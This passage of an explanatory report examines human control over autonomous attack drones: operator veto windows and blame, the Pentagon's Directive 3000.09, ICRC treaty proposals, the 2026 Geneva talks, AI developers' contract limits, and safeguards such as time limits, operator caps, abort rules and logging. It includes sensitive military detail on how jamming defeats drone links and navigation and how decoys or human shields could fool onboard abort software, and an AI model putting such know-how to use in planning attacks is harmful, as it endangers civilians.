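Suppose instead that the drone shows the operator a picture, then attacks unless the operator objects within five seconds. The operator now has a part in this particular killing, where previously they had approved only the area.

An operator with a clear picture and only one drone to watch may be able to notice a row of windows and press a button within five seconds. An operator who recognises the bus and does nothing meets both conditions of responsibility. A prosecutor might even argue that the operator intended the attack, if the court accepts that the crime can be committed by failing to act.

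If the video arrives two seconds late, however, the operator has only three seconds left to veto the strike. The operator may also be supervising nine other drones and see a grey shape labelled "military truck, 94 percent". The veto exists formally, but the operator has little real chance to use it. Blaming the operator as if the bus had been in plain view would create a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

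The veto doesn't reduce the commander's responsibility for sending the drone down a road with buses on it. It may increase that responsibility if the commander allowed a larger search area because of the veto, knowing that operators couldn't use it in time. The same applies to officials who approved a five-second limit without testing it.

Investigators could test whether the operator had a real chance to stop the attack by showing the same pictures to other trained operators, with the same delay and the same number of drones. If nine out of ten also let the attack continue, the people who designed and approved the procedure deserve more of the blame, but if nine out of ten stop it, the operator has more to explain.

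## What do the rules require of the people in charge, and which safeguards work?

No treaty in force in December 2026 requires a person to approve each attack by an autonomous drone, and neither does the Pentagon's directive. Commanders must still obey the general laws of war. The safeguards most likely to survive jamming are limits that people set before launch on what a drone may strike, where, and for how long. Safeguards that rely on an operator's attention tend to fail when the operator has to make many decisions at once.

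### What the Pentagon directive demands

Directive 3000.09 calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A 2018 US government paper explained that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. People can exercise this judgement without manual control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with due care and within the law. A commander who picks a search area for a drone can therefore comply without seeing any of its targets.

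The directive is stricter about engineering. Tests have to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or request the operator's input. Operators need training and a display they can easily understand. If the software changes, for instance because it has learned from new data, the Pentagon has to test the weapon again.

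Senior US defence officials review autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent, but a law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver.

Weapons that are only semi-autonomous can skip the reviews. The directive's phrase about "groups" of targets is unclear, so a programme office might avoid a review by describing its swarm as attacking one chosen tank formation. A swarm that hunts for any tank would need the review.

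These requirements come from the 2023 version of the directive. In June 2026 the White House allowed 90 days for an update, and that period ended by late September. The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, but it must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain why.

### Human control and the Red Cross proposals

Many governments and campaigners prefer the standard of meaningful human control, a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. This standard requires people to understand the weapon, foresee what it will do and be able to limit it.

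Governments disagree about when people must exercise this control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter on the Geneva talks, describes one option in which people must have control while the weapon selects and attacks a target, and another in which control beforehand can be enough in some situations. A Harpy crew would fail the first test because they have no part in the attack after launch, but they could pass the second if they know enough about the search area and the radar signals in the drone's library.

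The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that attack when they sense a person, or whose target profile represents one. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would get hold of them.

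Other autonomous weapons could attack only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC explains this limit with the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target during that trip, but it is a civilian bus again by the time a drone finds it. A tank rarely changes status this way.

The third proposal, from the ICRC, would prohibit the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. A commander would then need evidence of how the drone behaves in the kind of place where it will fly. Its average accuracy on a test range would not be enough if nobody knew how the software handles snow or farm machinery.

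| | Directive 3000.09 | Meaningful human control | ICRC proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a person approve each attack? | No | Disputed | No |
| May the weapon select people as targets? | Yes, subject to law and review | Depends on who defines the standard | No |
| Which objects may it select? | Any lawful target its users intend | Depends on who defines the standard | Military objectives by nature |
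| Limits on area and time | The weapon must keep to those its users intend | Users must be able to set them | Tight enough for users to anticipate the effects |
| Status | Binding inside the Pentagon | A political and ethical standard | Proposals for a treaty |

The ICRC's ban probably wouldn't cover a drone that locks on to a soldier after a pilot has marked him, because the pilot has selected the target. An army would need a separate rule to forbid this use.

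### What states cut from the Geneva text

The non-binding text of September 2026 says that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. But it is weaker than earlier drafts. The December 2025 draft limited targets to military objectives by nature. That limit was gone by July, and the ICRC complained about its removal.

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and other states insisted on further cuts in the last days of the talks, which removed the references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. The final version also lacks the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

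The loss of those four words matters to commanders because they rely on engineers to say how a drone will behave in the search area they approve. Under the earlier draft, states were to make that behaviour adequately predictable. The agreed text still calls for an understanding of a weapon's anticipated effects, but it gives a ministry fewer questions to ask a manufacturer.

According to the UN transcript of the last day, Turkey's delegate said that the text's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Turkey also opposed using the text as a step towards a binding treaty. Other states read the text differently, and because it is non-binding, it cannot settle the disagreement.

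### The November conference and the vote of 163 states

The treaty's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a mandate for experts to spend two years developing an instrument. They will also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters it settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

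At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate had said that existing law fully covers these weapons and that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting. Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to decide what form it takes. Under that approach, a government could regard choosing the V2U's search area as sufficient control.

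The American delegate was more positive about the talks, praising the passages on human judgement and asking for more work on how existing law applies and on when states should review a modified weapon. The United States also proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they carry out their obligations. The Straits Times reports that the United States, like Russia, prefers national guidelines to binding international rules. In a 2025 statement, the United States promoted its own draft articles, which 11 other states had endorsed by then.

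Treaty supporters say that existing law leaves gaps in accountability because it places duties on states and individuals, not machines. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert talks, described this argument in a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed treaty negotiations before the conference. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

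Support had grown quickly. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in early September, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count halfway through the conference. In October, 163 states voted for a resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee. The Red Cross describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. These numbers measure different things, since a state can want an instrument without wanting it to be binding.

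The General Assembly decides by majority, but the weapons convention requires consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a treaty there. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Russia, China and the United States never joined that ban, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states began to leave it in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack. A drone treaty without the main military powers might still influence what other armies buy, but it would not bind Russia, which flies the V2U.

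The Red Cross called the November result a missed opportunity. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". Until one is adopted, commanders have the general laws of war and any rules their own governments have written.

### Limits set by AI developers

Companies that sell AI to armed forces can write limits into their contracts. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he did not reject such weapons in principle.

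The Pentagon insisted on contracts that allow any lawful use, as defence secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January. After Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

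OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. The passage it published forbids using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require human control over each attack, the clause may rule out little that the Pentagon would otherwise allow. OpenAI also pointed out that the Pentagon would use its models through the cloud, which makes it hard to run them aboard a drone. Earlier, in February 2025, Google had dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons.

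A developer's ban on fully autonomous weapons prevents some formal delegation, as long as the company keeps the ban and the army has no other supplier. It doesn't cover de facto delegation, because when software recommends targets to a hurried officer, a person still officially makes the decision. It also hardly affects the cheap drones in Ukraine, whose guidance runs on small specialised programs. Nvidia computers turned up in Russian drones even though American export controls forbid such sales, so a supplier may have little control over who uses a product once it is widely available.

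### Limits on area, time and target

A commander can restrict a drone to one stretch of road, one type of vehicle and a 20-minute period. These limits keep formal delegation small because people decide in advance how much the software can choose. They don't help when an operator approves everything.

No published combat data compare strikes with wide and narrow limits, so the support for narrow limits comes mainly from arithmetic. In the invented supply-road case, cutting the search from 40 minutes to ten would lower the chance of attacking a bus from 18 percent to about 5 percent, if the buses are spread evenly. The drone would also be less likely to find a military truck, so commanders will want longer searches.

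The weapons convention already sets a strict time limit of this kind in its 1996 protocol on mines. At least 90 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Russia, China and the United States all accepted these limits. A rule for drones could similarly state how often the cut-off may fail.

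A time limit still works when jamming cuts the radio link, because the clock is inside the drone. An area limit is less reliable because the drone has to know where it is, and jammers also block satellite navigation. Some jammers transmit false signals that make a drone miscalculate its position.

Suppose a commander allows attacks in a square measuring 2 kilometres on each side, and the drone's estimate of its position may be wrong by up to 300 metres. To be sure of staying inside the square, the drone has to keep 300 metres from every edge by its own estimate. That leaves a square measuring 1.4 kilometres on each side, with about half the original area. If the error grows to a kilometre, no usable area remains, and the drone should break off the attack. A drone that navigates by comparing the ground with stored images may do better, except at night or after snowfall.

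A limit on which targets a drone may attack depends on how well its software recognises them. It works best for distinctive radar signals or large armoured vehicles, though an enemy can imitate a signal.

Time pressure leads to mistakes before the drone is launched. A commander who has lost sight of a rocket launcher may draw a larger search area to be sure of including it, without checking what else is inside. An army could require a second officer to approve any increase in the area. The delay might let the launcher escape, so that officer would have to be on duty and ready to answer immediately.

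### A cap on drones per operator

A cap on the number of drones per operator is meant to leave enough time for each decision, so that operators don't in practice hand decisions to the machine. Research on how many drones one person can control supports the idea, since operators overlooked drones even when they had only four. But nobody has published a trial comparing the mistakes of combat units working under different caps.

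The number of drones an operator supervises matters less than how many need a decision at once. Suppose each decision takes a minute, and each drone has a 10 percent chance of needing one in any given minute. While the operator deals with one drone, the chance that at least one other also needs a decision is 10 percent with two drones in total, about 34 percent with five (1 − 0.9⁴), and about 61 percent with ten (1 − 0.9⁹).

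This calculation assumes that each drone needs help independently of the others, which is false under jamming. A jammer that covers a valley disturbs every drone in it. Five video feeds may freeze in the same second, so a cap that worked well in training is too high when the drones are jammed. The cap therefore needs to be paired with a rule that a drone waiting for its operator must circle or go home, and never attack by default.

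Caps are also easy to raise, since a commander who is short of pilots or under attack can double the number of drones per operator with one order. A minimum time for examining each target may be a better rule, because it directly protects the operator's judgement. It wouldn't work against fast incoming drones, but in those cases the operator usually isn't deciding whether to kill people.

### Judging before the machine gives its advice

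An interface could hide the software's label until the operator has entered a judgement of the same picture. The operator would then have to look at the vehicle and its surroundings without relying on the label. This is meant to keep operators from leaving decisions to the software in practice, including by ignoring whatever it hasn't marked.

Evidence from outside the military is encouraging. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing its advice, while others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with designs that just showed a recommendation and an explanation. Participants tended to like the more effective designs less, so soldiers might dislike them too.

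But in the military experiments, Holbrook's participants and the American cadets with a robot or human adviser all gave their own answer first, and many still changed it. Answering first doesn't help people defend their opinion if they have no way to check who is right.

A stronger rule would allow a strike only if the operator's first judgement and the software both identify the target as an enemy. Suppose the operator is right 72 percent of the time and the software 90 percent, for both enemies and civilians, and that their errors are unrelated. An operator who always follows the software would attack 10 percent of the civilians it examines. Under the stronger rule, the share falls to 0.28 × 0.10, or 2.8 percent.

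This rule would also let more real enemies escape, 35 in every 100 instead of ten, because the two would agree on only 65 percent of them. Their errors are probably related, because the same smoke or tarpaulin can mislead both. An army might use the rule near a town and relax it in open country, or send disagreements to a second person with a better picture.

The method fails if jamming cuts off the picture, because the operator then has nothing to judge. It also takes seconds that aren't available once a drone is diving. It suits planned strikes much better. Given the time, planners in Minab who had examined recent images before seeing the database's description might have asked why a military base had a football field.

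### Training with software that fails

West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, but the two groups differed in too many ways to attribute the gap to training. More direct evidence supports one kind of training, in which people see the software fail.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested 24 people who supervised a simulated technical plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. During training, some participants saw the aid make wrong diagnoses, while the others only heard that it could. The first group later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though they did not always check everything. The researchers conclude that such training reduces complacency without necessarily eliminating it.

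For drone operators, this suggests exercises in which the software labels a tractor as a tank or misses people beside a launcher. They should also include frozen or delayed video, because an operator who has only practised with perfect video may not know when to stop trusting a bad picture. But too many false labels could teach operators to ignore good software, as the Australian trainees' loss of trust suggests.

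Training makes operators less likely to leave decisions to the machine in practice, but it can't give them more time to decide. A skilled operator might recognise a white cloth in one second where a beginner needs three, but neither can respond once the link is lost. Armies can also teach the wrong lesson, as when Patriot crews learned to default to the automated settings. A software update may also make earlier training wrong. Drone courses last only three or four weeks, so each exercise on rare failures leaves less time for learning to fly.

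### Calling off an attack

An abort function lets a person stop an attack that software has begun. It limits formal delegation if the operator notices the problem and the order reaches the weapon. Crews of piloted aircraft already do something similar. If a civilian walks into view after a Reaper has fired a laser-guided missile, the crew can sometimes steer the missile into open ground by moving the laser spot.

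The main design decision is what the drone does when no order arrives. If the link fails, a drone that needs approval holds fire, while one that attacks unless somebody vetoes it carries on, even if the operator is trying to stop it. Requiring approval is safer for people near the target, but armies buy terminal guidance precisely so that a drone can still hit the enemy after the link breaks.

A short time limit could preserve most of that advantage against portable jammers. A drone flying at 100 km/h needs 11 seconds to cross the 300 metres that such a jammer protects. An army could let a drone continue for at most 11 seconds after losing contact, and only towards a target that the operator had already marked. That would defeat the portable jammer but rule out the flights of almost two minutes without contact that the ZIR module allows. Drones under this rule would fail more often against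 larger jammers, so a commander facing those would be under pressure to extend the limit.

Eleven seconds is still long enough for a child to run towards a truck. Onboard software could abort the attack whenever it detects a person who wasn't there when the operator marked the target. This would work without a link, but the enemy might then place mannequins beside a gun or force civilians to stand there. The software would also be useless when the target is a soldier on foot. In that case, the only dependable way to abort is to have a pilot with a working link, which a fibre-optic cable provides.

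### Logs and planted errors

A log can record what the software proposed, what the operator was shown, how long the operator looked at it and what happened next. Logging does not by itself prevent either kind of delegation, but it can reveal de facto delegation, for instance if an operator has approved 400 proposals in a row, spending two seconds on each.

Investigators learned a lot from the USS Vincennes's recorded data and the Molniya's module in Zaporizhzhia, but only after people had died.

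Armies could also use logs to find careless checking earlier. Many airport X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of passengers' bags and record whether the screener notices. A targeting system could plant false proposals in the same way, including some with civilians beside a real target. These test cases must never reach a weapon, so it is safer to use them in exercises and recorded footage than in a live attack.

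Measuring how reliably an operator catches errors requires many planted errors. If an operator catches 16 of 20, the observed rate is 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 percent. If the operator catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71 to 87 percent. A single operator may take months to see 100 planted errors, so commanders would have to combine results across a unit or test people more intensively.

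Logging is the one safeguard here that adds no work for a busy operator, because a computer can do it even under time pressure. Jamming does damage the record, since the drone can't transmit its last seconds and the explosion usually destroys whatever it stored on board. The ground station can still save what the operator saw, when the link failed and what the drone had been ordered to do next. Someone outside the unit has to read the log, because a commander who gave each operator more drones has little reason to publish how that affected the operators' error rate.
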